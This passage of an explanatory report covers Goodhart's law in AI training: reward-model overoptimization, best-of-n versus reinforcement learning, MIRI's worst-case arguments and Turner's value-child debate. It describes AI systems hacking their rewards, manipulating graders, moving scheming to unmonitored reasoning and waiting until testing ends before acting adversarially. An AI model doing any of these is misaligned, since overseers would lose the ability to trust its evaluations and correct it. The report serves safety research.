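# Average-case and worst-case Goodhart: what changes when an optimizer anticipates its measure

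## Average accuracy, optimization pressure and the worst case

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stands for once people use it to guide their decisions. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*). A later wording is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." AI developers face this problem because they cannot fully specify what they want from a system, and so must train it on a proxy score.

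Goodhart's law gives little indication of how much optimization pressure makes a measure fail, or what kind. A score that is occasionally wrong may do no harm when a developer uses it to pick the best of a handful of answers, but a great deal of harm when an optimizer searches for its errors. Some AI safety researchers argue that a system able to work out how its score is produced will search for those errors, so designers should judge a learned measure by the worst result a capable searcher could get from it. Critics reply that a well-trained system doesn't look for errors, or that limited ability and limits on training keep the pressure low. The disagreement depends on a few quantities that are easy to confuse.

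Let x be an option: an essay, an answer, a plan. Let G(x) be its value on the true objective, meaning what the designer wants, and M(x) its value on the measure, the score that training or selection pushes up. Then

M(x) = G(x) + e(x),

where e(x) is the error. In the mildest case the error is random noise, independent of G. If both are normally distributed, an option's expected true value still rises with its score, only more slowly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the slope as Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(e)). With equal variances, an option that scores ten points above average is on average five points better. The winner disappoints, but choosing it was still right, and pushing harder on the score never makes things worse in expectation. Real trouble needs an error with some other shape, large in places that a search for high scores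 will reach.

### How a reward model becomes the target

In much of current AI, the measure is a trained network. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard procedure. Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it on answers written by people. They then show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. In one example from the survey, the prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One answer reads "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions change, and recommends checking recent sources. The person preferred the second answer, which was correct but also longer and more cautious. The recorded preference does not show which of these qualities led to the choice.

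Developers train a reward model on many such comparisons, usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single score r. They assume that a person prefers answer a to answer b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), and adjust the network to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding ten to every score would not change these probabilities.

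Next the developers optimize the language model against the reward model. The technical word for the language model in this role is the policy, π, a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. Reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, raises the quantity

E[r] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, usually the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the reference policy's, taken over the new policy's outputs, and τ sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from the reference. Developers include the penalty because, as Liu and colleagues explain, a policy without it may drift from the reference and exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

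A second AI system acting as judge, a suite of software tests, or a program that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem can take the reward model's place. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that all of these graders compress a rich objective into something narrower. A program that checks only final answers gives the same mark to a sound derivation and to a lucky guess with invented working. Giving both the same mark is also an error, even though each mark is correct under the checker's rule.

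### What held-out accuracy measures

Developers usually measure a reward model's accuracy on comparisons held out from its training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy, for a given prompt and a distribution D over pairs of answers, as the probability that the reward model ranks a pair drawn from D in the same order as the true objective does.

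Everything depends on D. A kind of answer that is rare under D contributes almost nothing to the figure, however badly the model scores it. Ten thousand comparisons will most likely contain no instance at all of an answer that turns up once in a million. Accuracy also counts a narrow misordering and a disastrous one alike. So a high figure is evidence about average-case error, the typical gap between measure and true objective on ordinary inputs. It is close to no evidence about worst-case error, the largest gap that an optimizer could reach within stated limits, such as a number of attempts or a distance from the reference policy. (How much an optimizer can lose when only the average error is known is a mathematical question of its own.)

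Optimization also changes the inputs to the reward model. The deep-learning text *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a "reward-model generalization gap" as the difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences on its training distribution and on the optimized policy's answers. The new policy may produce more answers with lengths, formats or styles that were rare in the training comparisons, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

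Benchmark studies support some of this. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from a fixed language model, and found a correlation of 0.87 between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the answers it picked. When they trained policies by reinforcement learning against 17 reward models, accuracy predicted the results less well. Results levelled off once a reward model was decent, and some of the highest-scoring reward models helped little when they came from a different base model than the policy. They conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training. *R-Align* (2026) likewise reports that, for reward models that write out their reasoning, accuracy on preference labels only weakly predicted training results. A score that also took the quality of the reasoning into account predicted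 them much better, with a correlation of 0.947 on one benchmark.

None of this isolates the effect of exploited errors. Razin and colleagues prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training very slow if its scores barely differ among the answers the policy tends to give. A weak link between accuracy and results could therefore come from slow learning as well as from policies exploiting errors in the measure.

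### An example with three outputs

An example in the economist Joshua Gans's *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) separates the two kinds of error. A prompt has only three possible outputs, and the true value of each is the probability that it is acceptable. The measure gives 60 per cent weight to that probability and 40 per cent to a spurious feature, on which the rare output C has the maximum value.

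| Output | Reference probability | True value | Measured score | Error, recentred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 | −0.09 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 | +0.07 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 | +0.43 |

The last column shows the error, which is the score minus the true value, shifted to average zero under the reference policy. The shift doesn't matter because comparisons determine only the differences between scores. The typical size of the error is about 0.09, but on C it is 0.43.

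The measure would do well in a test on held-out data. It correctly ranks A above B, and those two make up 98 per cent of what the reference policy produces. It also correctly orders about 92 per cent of pairs of different outputs drawn from that policy. But C, the worst of the three outputs, scores highest on the measure.

The outcome depends on the strength of the optimization. Suppose the optimizer draws n candidates from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n. The results below follow from Gans's numbers.

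| Candidates drawn | Chance that C wins | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.743 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.844 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.762 |
| 19 | 32% | 0.741 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.466 |

Mild selection helps because it mostly replaces B with A. The benefit peaks at four candidates, and with nineteen or more the result is worse than with no selection. Gans himself considers reinforcement learning with a shrinking penalty for moving away from the reference policy. As the penalty approaches zero, the policy comes to produce only C, and the expected true value falls from 0.743 to 0.4.

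Gans chose the numbers to make the point, so the example shows that the pattern is possible, but not how common it is. The problem is also easier to detect here than it could be, because every misordered pair involves C, and a developer who read through the mistakes instead of stopping at the 92 per cent figure would notice. If C were a million times rarer, no test set of ordinary size would contain it. Best-of-100 would almost never find it either, so the kind of optimizer matters as well as the amount of optimization.

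### Selecting, searching and anticipating

A school that wants pupils to reason well about history might set an essay test. Suppose the marker is competent but overworked, and gives too much credit for dates. An essay of only dates would get full marks, though no pupil has ever handed one in.

One kind of pressure is selection among existing candidates. If the school awards a prize for the best of thirty scripts, the winner is probably a good historian who also likes dates. Nobody wrote differently because of the prize, so the list of bare dates can win only if some pupil produced it by chance. Best-of-n sampling similarly reweights what the reference policy already does, and it is unlikely to reach an output of probability p until n is near 1/p.

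Step-by-step search can move further from its starting point because each change builds on the last successful version, provided that the intermediate steps also raise the score. Suppose a pupil sits a practice paper every week, changes something each time, and keeps whatever raised the mark. By the end of the year the essays are full of dates, and the pupil can't explain why they do well. Reinforcement learning against a reward model works in a similar way. Gao and colleagues compared it with best-of-n, using a large reward model in place of human judges and training smaller ones to imitate it. Under both methods, the true score first rose and then fell as optimization continued. Simple independent noise cannot produce that fall. They also found that best-of-n stays close to the starting policy, with a KL divergence that grows roughly with the logarithm of n, whereas reinforcement learning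 moved much further away for a comparable gain.

Both are blind optimization: the process responds to scores and contains no account of where the scores come from.

The remaining kind of pressure is reasoning from a model of how the score is computed. A pupil gets hold of the marking scheme, or works out from a few returned scripts that the marker is counting dates, and hands in the list of bare dates at the first sitting, without relying on luck or gradual improvement. In this report, an anticipating optimizer is one that represents its measure and uses that representation to choose what to try. A pupil who knows the marking scheme but writes an honest essay anyway is not an anticipating optimizer in this sense. Anticipation comes in degrees, since a pupil may misjudge the marker and waste the effort.

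The rarity of an error protects against blind selection, because a rare output takes many draws to find. In Gans's example, C takes about fifty draws to turn up, and an output with a probability of one in a billion takes about a billion. For an anticipating optimizer, the difficulty of finding an error depends on how well it predicts the grader's scores, and hardly at all on how often ordinary behaviour produces the error. Average-case error weights each mistake by its frequency under the reference policy, but that frequency doesn't indicate which mistakes this optimizer will find. Step-by-step search falls between the two, since it can reach a rare error when a rewarding path leads there.

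### Where the subject sits among Goodhart effects

Manheim and Garrabrant sort the ways a measure fails under optimization into four categories. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for an imperfect score also selects for its noise, so the top scorer tends to be less good than the score suggests. In extremal Goodhart, very high scores occur under conditions unlike those in which the score was seen to track the goal. In causal Goodhart, someone acts on the score or on something that feeds into it and breaks its connection with the goal, as when a teacher alters the grades. In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with its own goals exploits someone else's reliance on the measure.

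An anticipating optimizer belongs in the adversarial category. The categories overlap, and Manheim and Garrabrant note that an adversary can work through any of the other mechanisms. The pupil with the list of dates exploits an extremal error, and the case is adversarial because the pupil does so on purpose. An unsigned critique, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, argues that the adversarial category is too broad to be of much use, and that it refers to agents while the regressional and extremal categories refer to statistics. The first objection has some force. "Anticipating" is narrower because it describes how an optimizer chooses what to try, without specifying its other goals.

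The adversary may be an outside party, such as a tutoring firm that sells essays written to the marking scheme, or it may be the optimizer itself. Manheim and Garrabrant call incentives that backfire "cobra effects", after the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. In their model, the authority adds its own metric to the agent's existing goals, and the agent finds a way the authority had not considered to raise the metric. Training against a reward model has the same structure if the trained system comes to pursue the score. In 2022, Gao and colleagues described adversarial Goodhart as the case in which "the policy actively manipulates the proxy". They thought the models in their experiments were too weak to do this, and warned that the regularities they had measured might break down once models could.

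## The view that learned objectives must survive a worst-case search

The case for judging a learned measure by its worst failures comes mainly from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. They include Scott Garrabrant, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute. Their argument is spread across essays, a dialogue and a talk, and it has three premises and two conclusions.

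1. A learned measure overrates some options.
2. A search for high scores favours the options that the measure overrates.
3. An optimizer that models its measure can find those options without luck, however rare they are in ordinary behaviour.
4. So the measure's average error on ordinary inputs stops predicting how good the optimizer's choice will be.
5. So designers should judge the measure by the largest error that the optimizer could reach.

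Hardly anyone disputes that learned measures overrate some options. Developers train a reward model on comparisons that cover only a tiny fraction of the possible answers.

A few lines of algebra show why high scores and overrating go together. Recall that the score M(x) is the true value G(x) plus an error e(x). Let w be the option with the highest score and b the option with the highest true value. Since M(w) is at least M(b),

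G(b) − G(w) ≤ e(w) − e(b).

The left side of the inequality is what the designer loses by trusting the score. This loss cannot exceed the amount by which the measure overrates the highest-scoring option relative to the best one. That is why a worst-case standard is appealing. If no option within reach has an error larger than ε in either direction, the loss is at most 2ε, however clever the optimizer is. An average error of ε gives no such guarantee.

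The search also tends to end up where the grader had the least training data. According to Wang and colleagues, superficial signs of quality dominate the score there.

### How optimization amplifies small errors

In "Optimization Amplifies" (2018), Garrabrant asks why AI safety should need the precision of mathematicians. The essay begins with the puzzle of finding, for a given n, the smallest number above 1 that can be written with only 0s and 1s in every base from 2 to n. The answer for n = 5 is 82,000, but nobody knows whether such a number exists for n = 6.

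A mathematician would call the question open, but a scientist would say that there is clearly no such number. About 2^k numbers with k digits in base 6 use only 0s and 1s. Each has at least k digits in base 5, and if those digits behave like random digits, each is a 0 or a 1 with probability 2/5. The expected number of solutions of length k is then below 2^k × (2/5)^k = (4/5)^k, which shrinks quickly as k grows. A search of all numbers up to 2,000 digits has found none. Garrabrant agrees with the scientist, and would rather stake the world's survival on there being no such number than accept a 1 per cent chance of the world's destruction.

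He thinks this style of reasoning fails when something is optimizing. Suppose a million numbers come independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Garrabrant puts the chance that a randomly chosen one exceeds 4 at about 0.006 per cent. That is in fact the chance of falling more than four standard deviations from the mean in either direction, and the chance of exceeding 4 is half as large, about 0.003 per cent. The slip makes no difference to his point. If someone picks the largest of the million instead, the chance that it exceeds 4 is

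1 − (1 − 0.0000317)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 2 × 10^−14.

About 32 of the numbers exceed 4 on average, and the search has to find only one. If the numbers were a measure's errors, a tester who checked a thousand at random would have about a 3 per cent chance of seeing one above 4. The example makes real measures look a little worse than they are, because it selects directly on the error, whereas an optimizer selects on the score. How far that raises the error depends on how much of the variation in scores comes from error.

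His other example concerns small mistakes in the target. The numbers now come uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1, and the optimizer picks the one furthest from a target of .499. The upper end has a slight advantage because 1 is .501 away from the target and 0 is only .499 away. Moving the target to .501 gives the advantage to the lower end. With the target at .499, any number above .998 is further away than any number below the target can be. If none of the n numbers is above .998, the two ends are equally likely to win. The lower end therefore wins with probability ½ × 0.998^n.

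| Numbers to choose from | Upper end wins, target .499 | Upper end wins, target .501 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 49% |
| 100 | 59% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 7% |
| 10,000 | all but about one time in a billion | about one time in a billion |

Garrabrant compares a case with ten numbers to one with a million. With ten, the two targets give such similar results that it would take thousands of trials to tell them apart, but with a million they give opposite results almost every time. A designer who tested only under weak optimization would have no warning that an error of 0.002 in the target mattered.

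The reversal depends on two very different options that score almost equally. One reader of the essay objected that strange cases become important only if they happen to be optimal, or if ignoring them leaves an algorithm open to exploitation, and that some problems have neither feature. That seems right. The examples show how optimization can turn a negligible error into a decisive one, but a designer still has to ask whether a particular measure has such errors. Garrabrant wants the kind of understanding that engineers have of steam engines. He doesn't ask for certainty that a system is safe, which he thinks is impossible.

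### Goodhart's Curse

Yudkowsky coined the term "Goodhart's Curse" for the combination of Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse. The optimizer's curse, a term from decision analysis, is the disappointment that follows from choosing the action with the highest estimated value, even if every estimate is right on average.

In one of his examples there are ten actions, each with an unbiased estimate of its value. Five are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The highest estimate among the good actions will be about $12, and each bad action has a 37 per cent chance of seeming better than that. Someone who picks the action with the highest estimate will therefore choose a bad one about nine times in ten and lose about $17 on average. Unbiased estimates still lead to a loss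 here because picking the highest one favours the actions whose values are least certain.

Decision analysts correct for this by pulling each estimate towards a prior expectation, and pulling harder where the estimate is noisier. With the right prior and the right noise levels, the five bad actions would stop looking attractive. Yudkowsky replies that the prior and the noise levels are themselves estimates, and that a wide enough search will find the places where they are wrong.

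He gives a similar answer to the proposal that an AI should treat its goal as uncertain and avoid options it is unsure about. Suppose designers define human values as whatever a certain formal procedure would extract from human brains. At first the AI has only a rough idea of the result, so it treats people's protests as evidence. Later it scans a brain and runs the procedure. If the designers got the procedure slightly wrong, so that the result is "feed humans heroin", the AI is now certain of the wrong goal and no longer treats protests as evidence. It was cautious earlier only because it did not know what the procedure would yield, and it never doubted that the procedure was the right one.

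Yudkowsky concedes that nobody had convincingly written out the exact conditions under which the curse applies. If score and true value are positively correlated normal variables, taking the highest score remains the best policy. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes part of the missing condition, which concerns how quickly extreme values become rare in the tails of the true-value and error distributions. When extreme true values are more common than extreme errors, strong selection on the score continues to help. As the error's tail gets heavier relative to that of true value, selection first becomes useless and then harmful, with expected true value falling as the score rises. The premise that search favours overrated options therefore holds, but those options may still be excellent, with somewhat inflated scores.

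*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within a formal model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing expected reward will cause a catastrophe unless designers use an astronomical number of bits to specify the reward. The theorem assumes that the agent has this capability and actually maximizes the specified reward.

### The analogy with computer security

Yudkowsky's argument for the premise about modelling the measure is clearest in a fictional dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). A security professional called Coral imagines a program that takes one kilobyte of input, so it has 2^8,000 possible inputs, or about 10^2,400. Suppose that 10^100 of them make it misbehave. At a billion random inputs a second, the program would not meet one of these before the end of the universe. An attacker who understands the program may still find one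 by reading the code to see where it breaks, and the rarity of such inputs does little to prevent this.

Coral says, "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part," correcting her listener's conclusion that security is hard because the attacker may be cleverer than the programmer. A program with no faults is safe even from a genius, but any process that selects for rare faults endangers a program that has them.

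*AI safety mindset*, Yudkowsky's entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, explains the difference in terms of logic. A bridge builder has to find one design that stands up, while a cryptographer has to find one that defeats every attack within the opponent's reach. Surviving all attacks so far is evidence in a design's favour, but the next attack may still work. Held-out accuracy is weaker evidence, since nobody chose the test cases to break the measure.

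The entry also gives an example of a measure that looks sound until someone searches for the highest possible score. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an AI rewarded for getting better at compressing its sensory data would do science and make art. Both do help with compression, since a law of physics, for example, is a short description of many observations. But the AI could score far higher than any scientific discovery would allow by building a device that emits an encrypted stream of zeros and later reveals the key. The stream looks like incompressible noise until the key lets the AI compress it to almost nothing. An AI would be very unlikely to stumble on this while doing science, but might soon think of it if it knew how the score worked. This thought experiment shows where the maximum lies, but leaves open whether any trained system would look for it.

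The phrase "security mindset" comes from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. Yudkowsky uses it to mean more than imagining attacks and blocking them, which he calls ordinary paranoia. An ordinarily paranoid programmer who worries about a stolen password file hides the file, then encrypts it and hides the key. The better solution is to store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. The programmer then no longer has to assume that nobody can read the file.

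For a reward model, ordinary paranoia would mean listing the known ways to fool it and penalizing each one. Yudkowsky wants designs that don't rely on the AI failing to find another. He says designers should never have an AI run "a search that will hurt you if the search comes up non-empty". The encyclopedia entry turns this into what he calls the Omni Test, which a design fails if the AI would do harm once it suddenly knew everything and could do anything. Such a design is faulty even if the AI is currently too weak to hurt anyone. This test is stricter than conclusion 5, which limits attention to errors the optimizer could reach. Yudkowsky distrusts that limit because someone has to estimate how capable the system is, and the estimate may be wrong.

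### Why the most dangerous failures may appear last

*Embedded Agency*, by Abram Demski and Garrabrant, gives a reason to doubt that errors appear gradually enough for designers to increase optimization a little, look at the results and stop in time. They suggest that the four kinds of Goodhart failure that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished appear roughly in this order as optimization grows: regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial.

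They put adversarial failure last for two reasons. An adversary that understands its situation has a motive to wait until testing is over before manipulating anything. And an adversary produced by the system's own optimization will not exist until that optimization is strong enough to create it. They argue that a large and rich enough space of possible strategies is bound to contain some adversarial ones, so a search may find them even though nobody put them there.

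If they are right, good results at low optimization pressure are little evidence about the most serious failure. A designer who has seen regressional errors and corrected for them may wrongly conclude that the problem is under control. But the order is generalized from arguments rather than measurements, and it can't hold everywhere. The pupil who gets hold of the marking scheme exploits the marker on the first test, without any search. Adversarial failure depends on the information an optimizer has as well as how hard it optimizes, and a system could acquire that information early.

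### Strong optimization and hostile optimization

Both supporters and critics sometimes conflate two claims that run through these writings. The first is that any strong optimization amplifies errors in its target. The second is that an intelligent adversary, a system that works against its designers, will be present. Garrabrant asserts the first and says explicitly that he doesn't mean only adversarial optimization. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) finds the same view across the research on reward hacking, which holds that the gap between proxy and true quality widens with optimization pressure and comes from the proxy, whatever the optimizer intends.

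Soares makes the same distinction in a 2017 talk that the Future of Life Institute published. He says AI systems must be "robust to intelligent searches for loopholes" because the extreme cases where code breaks are often where an objective reaches its maximum. He says the problem he is highlighting is not that AI systems might act adversarially, although he argues earlier in the talk that systems with substantially different objectives are likely to end up competing for limited resources. In one of his examples, the researchers Bird and Layzell used a simple evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm ignored the capacitor they had provided and instead used tracks on the circuit board as a radio, which picked up an oscillating signal from the test equipment and played it back. The algorithm was only a blind hill-climbing process,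 but it found an error in the measure that the designers hadn't imagined.

The circuit supports the claim about amplification, but it also shows that amplification can occur without the optimizer modelling its measure. The algorithm had no model of its test. It succeeded because the space of circuits was small and step-by-step improvement could reach the radio. An optimizer needs a model of its measure only to find errors that blind search would be unlikely to reach.

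A commenter on the Arbital entry pressed Yudkowsky on the same distinction, between optimizing a system for X, getting X and regretting it, and optimizing for X but getting a system that pursues some other goal, Y. The commenter found it sensible to assume that a maximizer might maximize very well, but much more speculative to assume that impressive results from gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, may bring a malicious superintelligence with them. Yudkowsky answered that getting Y is the default. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but they ended up with no explicit drive towards it. He also connected this to security, because a capable system with goal Y might pretend to have goal X. His answer explains why he expects an adversary, but the arithmetic in Garrabrant's examples doesn't support that expectation, which needs separate evidence about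 what training produces.

Ben Pace's essay *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019) assumes that powerful adversaries will exist. A system is useful if it does what its builders want in the conditions they expect, and secure if it continues to do so when a stronger optimizer is trying to turn it to other ends. Pace argues that work on one may do little for the other, and illustrates this with prisoners who do jobs around a prison. If guards start watching office block 17, they can reward good work and punish plotting there. They will get more useful work, but the prisoners will dig their escape tunnel in block 18. Similarly, a tool that reveals part of an AI's reasoning might improve its ordinary work while any scheming moves to the parts nobody can read.

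Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whose remarks had prompted the essay, agreed that security is necessary if there are powerful adversarial optimizers, but he thought it better not to build any. People might coordinate to avoid the most dangerous systems, or each generation of AI might help align a slightly stronger successor. He wrote that it would be odd to accept that an AI will be hostile and far more powerful, and then try to make everything secure against it.

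A commenter replied to Shah that Yudkowsky also wants to avoid creating an adversary and has no hope of defeating one, which corrects a common misreading of the MIRI position. Under Yudkowsky's proposed "Non-Adversarial Principle", an AI's design should never set its intelligence against that of its operators. On this account, security thinking belongs at the design stage, where designers ask what a strong search would find so that they can avoid starting one that finds something harmful. Shah answered that he had understood this aim and had been responding to Pace's arguments. He and the MIRI researchers disagree about how hard the aim is to achieve. Yudkowsky thinks that strong optimization produces adversaries unless designers take great care. Shah expects a broad range of designs to avoid them, and thinks designers need a very low rate of accidental failure, since nothing would be actively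 working against their precautions.

### Which premises are in dispute

The premise that search favours overrated options holds mainly under certain conditions. The harm depends on how heavy the tails of the error are and on how much pressure the optimizer applies. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* includes a catastrophe theorem, but it also shows that however few bits designers use to describe what they want, some proxy improves on current performance if they constrain the agent's capabilities enough.

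Critics object most directly to the premise about an optimizer that models its measure. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope argues that machine learning is unlike computer security because training contains no adversary looking for flaws. A system could also know a lot about its grader without using that knowledge. The arguments above show what an optimizer that models its measure could reach if it tried, but experiments are needed to establish whether trained systems try.

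Some critics accept all three premises but still reject the worst-case standard. They argue that a guarantee against every reachable error may take more money or time than developers have, and that developers may do better to correct failures as they appear. Yudkowsky answers that this approach works only while the failures are small enough to survive.

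## The view that a well-trained system does not search for errors

An error in a measure does harm only if some process finds it. If a reward model would give full marks to a certain string of nonsense, that error is harmless as long as nothing produces the string. Many critics of the worst-case standard start from this point. They accept that a capable searcher could find large errors in almost any learned measure, but they deny that training on a measure has to produce a system that searches for them.

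Training on a grader's scores adjusts the network, and its later behavior depends on what those adjustments produced. They may have produced a goal of getting high scores, or only habits, concepts and aims that happened to score well. Similarly, a pupil whose teacher praises careful reading may come to love either the praise or the reading.

### Wanting a good evaluation and wanting the thing evaluated

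The AI safety researcher Alex Turner developed this distinction in a series of essays in 2022. One of them, *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, returns to his example of a mother whose son is misbehaving at school. If she could choose what he cares about, she could make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. Turner calls the first boy value-child and the second evaluation-child.

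At first the two children act alike, because evaluation-child knows no better way to please his mother than to work. As he comes to understand her, he notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher and rates plans slightly higher when they involve him. He works a little less and spends more time near the gym. Once he is far more intelligent than she is, he studies in detail how she evaluates plans. He discovers that if he writes a strange sequence of scribbles on a blackboard, his model of her returns a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. A high rating is all he wants, so he has no reason not to write them. Value-child has no reason to write the scribbles, because writing them isn't hard work.

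Evaluation-child chooses the plan with the highest rating, whether its rating comes from the plan's true value or from an error. He is the purest kind of anticipating optimizer. Value-child also makes errors of judgement, so he will sometimes overrate a plan. But carrying out a plan that looks good only because of an error is a failure by his own standards.

Turner agrees with the MIRI researchers about evaluation-child. He was about 95 per cent confident that nobody would train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent AI, and about 90 per cent confident even if the grader was somewhat more intelligent than the AI. He also notes that a simple goal doesn't make the problem easier, because a superintelligent AI that wants a high rating for its noughts and crosses could still do best by manipulating whoever gives the rating. Turner concludes that the difficulty comes from the design,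 not the goal, and that developers should stop trying to build AI systems whose aim is a high evaluation. He applies this to evaluations by human overseers, reward models and idealized versions of human judgement. He cites Yudkowsky's Non-Adversarial Principle in support, since such a design pits one part of the system against another.

Turner's objection doesn't apply to the use of a grader in training, or to every agent that compares plans. A man who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not seeking evaluations. He would be if his only aim were to find the plan he would rate most fun. Turner suggests telling the two cases apart by imagining that someone offers to reveal the plan the man would rate highest out of all possible plans. An evaluation-seeker would be desperate to have it. The ordinary man might be curious, but he wouldn't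 carry it out just because of its rating.

### Why an AI that values diamonds would avoid fakes

Turner's main example is an AI that values diamonds because its developers rewarded it for collecting them. It recognizes diamonds with a learned concept, a pattern of network activity that real diamonds trigger. Like any learned classifier, this concept has flaws, and some strange input would trigger it more strongly than any real diamond. The question is why the AI would look for that input.

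Turner compares two things the AI could think about. It could look for better ways to synthesize diamonds, or it could imagine in detail a hostile superintelligence that tries to persuade it that imagining superintelligences produces diamonds. If it imagined this, it might be persuaded. But the AI chooses what to think about next as it makes any other decision, by predicting how many diamonds will result. It predicts that research on synthesis will produce more, so it does the research and never meets the argument that might have fooled it. An AI that wanted high evaluations could make the same predictions and would look for the argument.

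This story relies on shard theory, an account of values that Turner developed with Quintin Pope. In shard theory, a value is an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. A person's liking for candy might consist of thousands of small rules, such as reaching for candy that is in view, planning to get some when hungry, and salivating at the word "candy". Someone who stopped salivating at the word would still like candy. Such values don't score every possible plan, so Turner thinks it is a mistake to ask which plan would maximize them or to require them to give the right answer on every input.

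He also describes a man who is kind and considerate except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive towards his wife. If the man knows this about himself and isn't already in the house, his values will lead him to stay away from it, even though they fail badly on that one input.

### The planner as a source of misleading inputs

The most direct reply to Turner is that an AI's planner can come up with a fake diamond even if no part of the AI aims for one. A capable AI will probably generate many candidate plans, predict their consequences, and pass the predictions to whatever network embodies its values. If it then keeps the plan with the highest output, its planner is searching for inputs that maximize the output of a flawed network, much as researchers do when they try to fool an image classifier.

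Turner's pseudocode sketch of such an agent is open to this reply. The agent starts with a plan to do nothing and samples five possible changes. It adopts a change if its diamond value rates the predicted consequences more highly, and it repeats this until it can find no further improvement. This is step-by-step search on a learned score, which can pass over the best options and choose ones that the score overrates by mistake. Turner calls the sketch preliminary and says it leaves a lot out.

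He expects the AI to consider plans that are far from the extreme errors, much as people do in everyday life. That helps only while the search is small. Suppose one in a billion of the plans the AI would naturally think of exploits an error in its concept of a diamond. A search through a trillion plans will then include about a thousand such plans, and they will tend to score highest.

Turner answers that the AI also chooses how to plan. His essay includes a version of this argument by Vivek Hebbar, a commenter on the earlier essays. An AI deciding how to plan can use its own evaluator to rate the method "search very widely and do whatever scores highest". The evaluator includes a rough model of its own workings, so it predicts that the search will find bad plans that score very highly. It therefore gives the method a low rating, and the AI plans another way.

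An evaluator that is accurate on average may be good enough to keep the AI away from searches that would be safe only with a perfect evaluator. The AI judges a planning method with the same flawed evaluator, so an error could mislead it here too, but a short description of a method is an ordinary input that nothing has selected for its power to mislead. The AI also only needs to know that its evaluator makes errors, not where they are.

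The argument depends on the AI having control over its planner. A chess program searches millions of positions because its programmers wrote it that way, and it has no means of rejecting the search as unwise. If developers build a wide search into an AI system, or if training produces one that runs automatically, the AI's judgement about good ways to plan may have no effect on it. Developers also have a reason to build such a search, because considering more plans turns up better ones, though it also turns up more misleading ones. One critic of Turner's essays argued that planning is too useful for people to give up, so safety researchers need a way to get its benefits without the danger. Turner replied that he doesn't object to planning itself, only to designs that make a high evaluation its aim.

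Another commenter argued that Turner describes an immature mind. Suppose that value-child goes to live on a tropical island with an indulgent grandmother and has to study from recorded lectures. The situations that used to trigger his good habits are gone. To get any work done, he has to recognize that he values hard work, make it an explicit goal and plan for it. The commenter expects a mature AI to do this with all its values and eventually combine them into a single function that it maximizes. Goodhart's law would then apply again. A second commenter replied that the decision to adopt an explicit goal also comes from the boy's existing values, and that those values would resist a change that sacrificed them. When children learn not to kill, few of them abandon that value for a theory as adults. That is reassuring about people, but an AI might be able to rewrite its own mind more thoroughly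 than any human ever has.

Turner imagines Nate Soares raising a similar objection, that if becoming more intelligent means considering more options, the problem returns as the AI improves itself. Turner answers that an AI that cares about diamonds won't want to become "smart" in a way that leaves it deluded about them. The imagined Soares replies that the AI then has its own alignment problem with its successors. Turner mostly accepts this, but he thinks the AI would have advantages in solving that problem and expects it to succeed.

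Turner has to assume that the AI understands its own weaknesses well enough to foresee which ways of thinking would mislead it, that it controls its planning, and that both remain true as it becomes more capable. His opponents have to assume that the planner is powerful enough to reach large errors, and that the AI either can't foresee them or can't stop the search. We can't tell which assumptions are true of a system just from knowing that developers trained it with a grader.

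### Whether the AI has the right values to begin with

Turner's argument also starts from an AI that already values diamonds. In the discussion of his essays, Rohin Shah asked how the mother is supposed to produce value-child rather than almost-value-child, who values challenging work and so enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades get worse.

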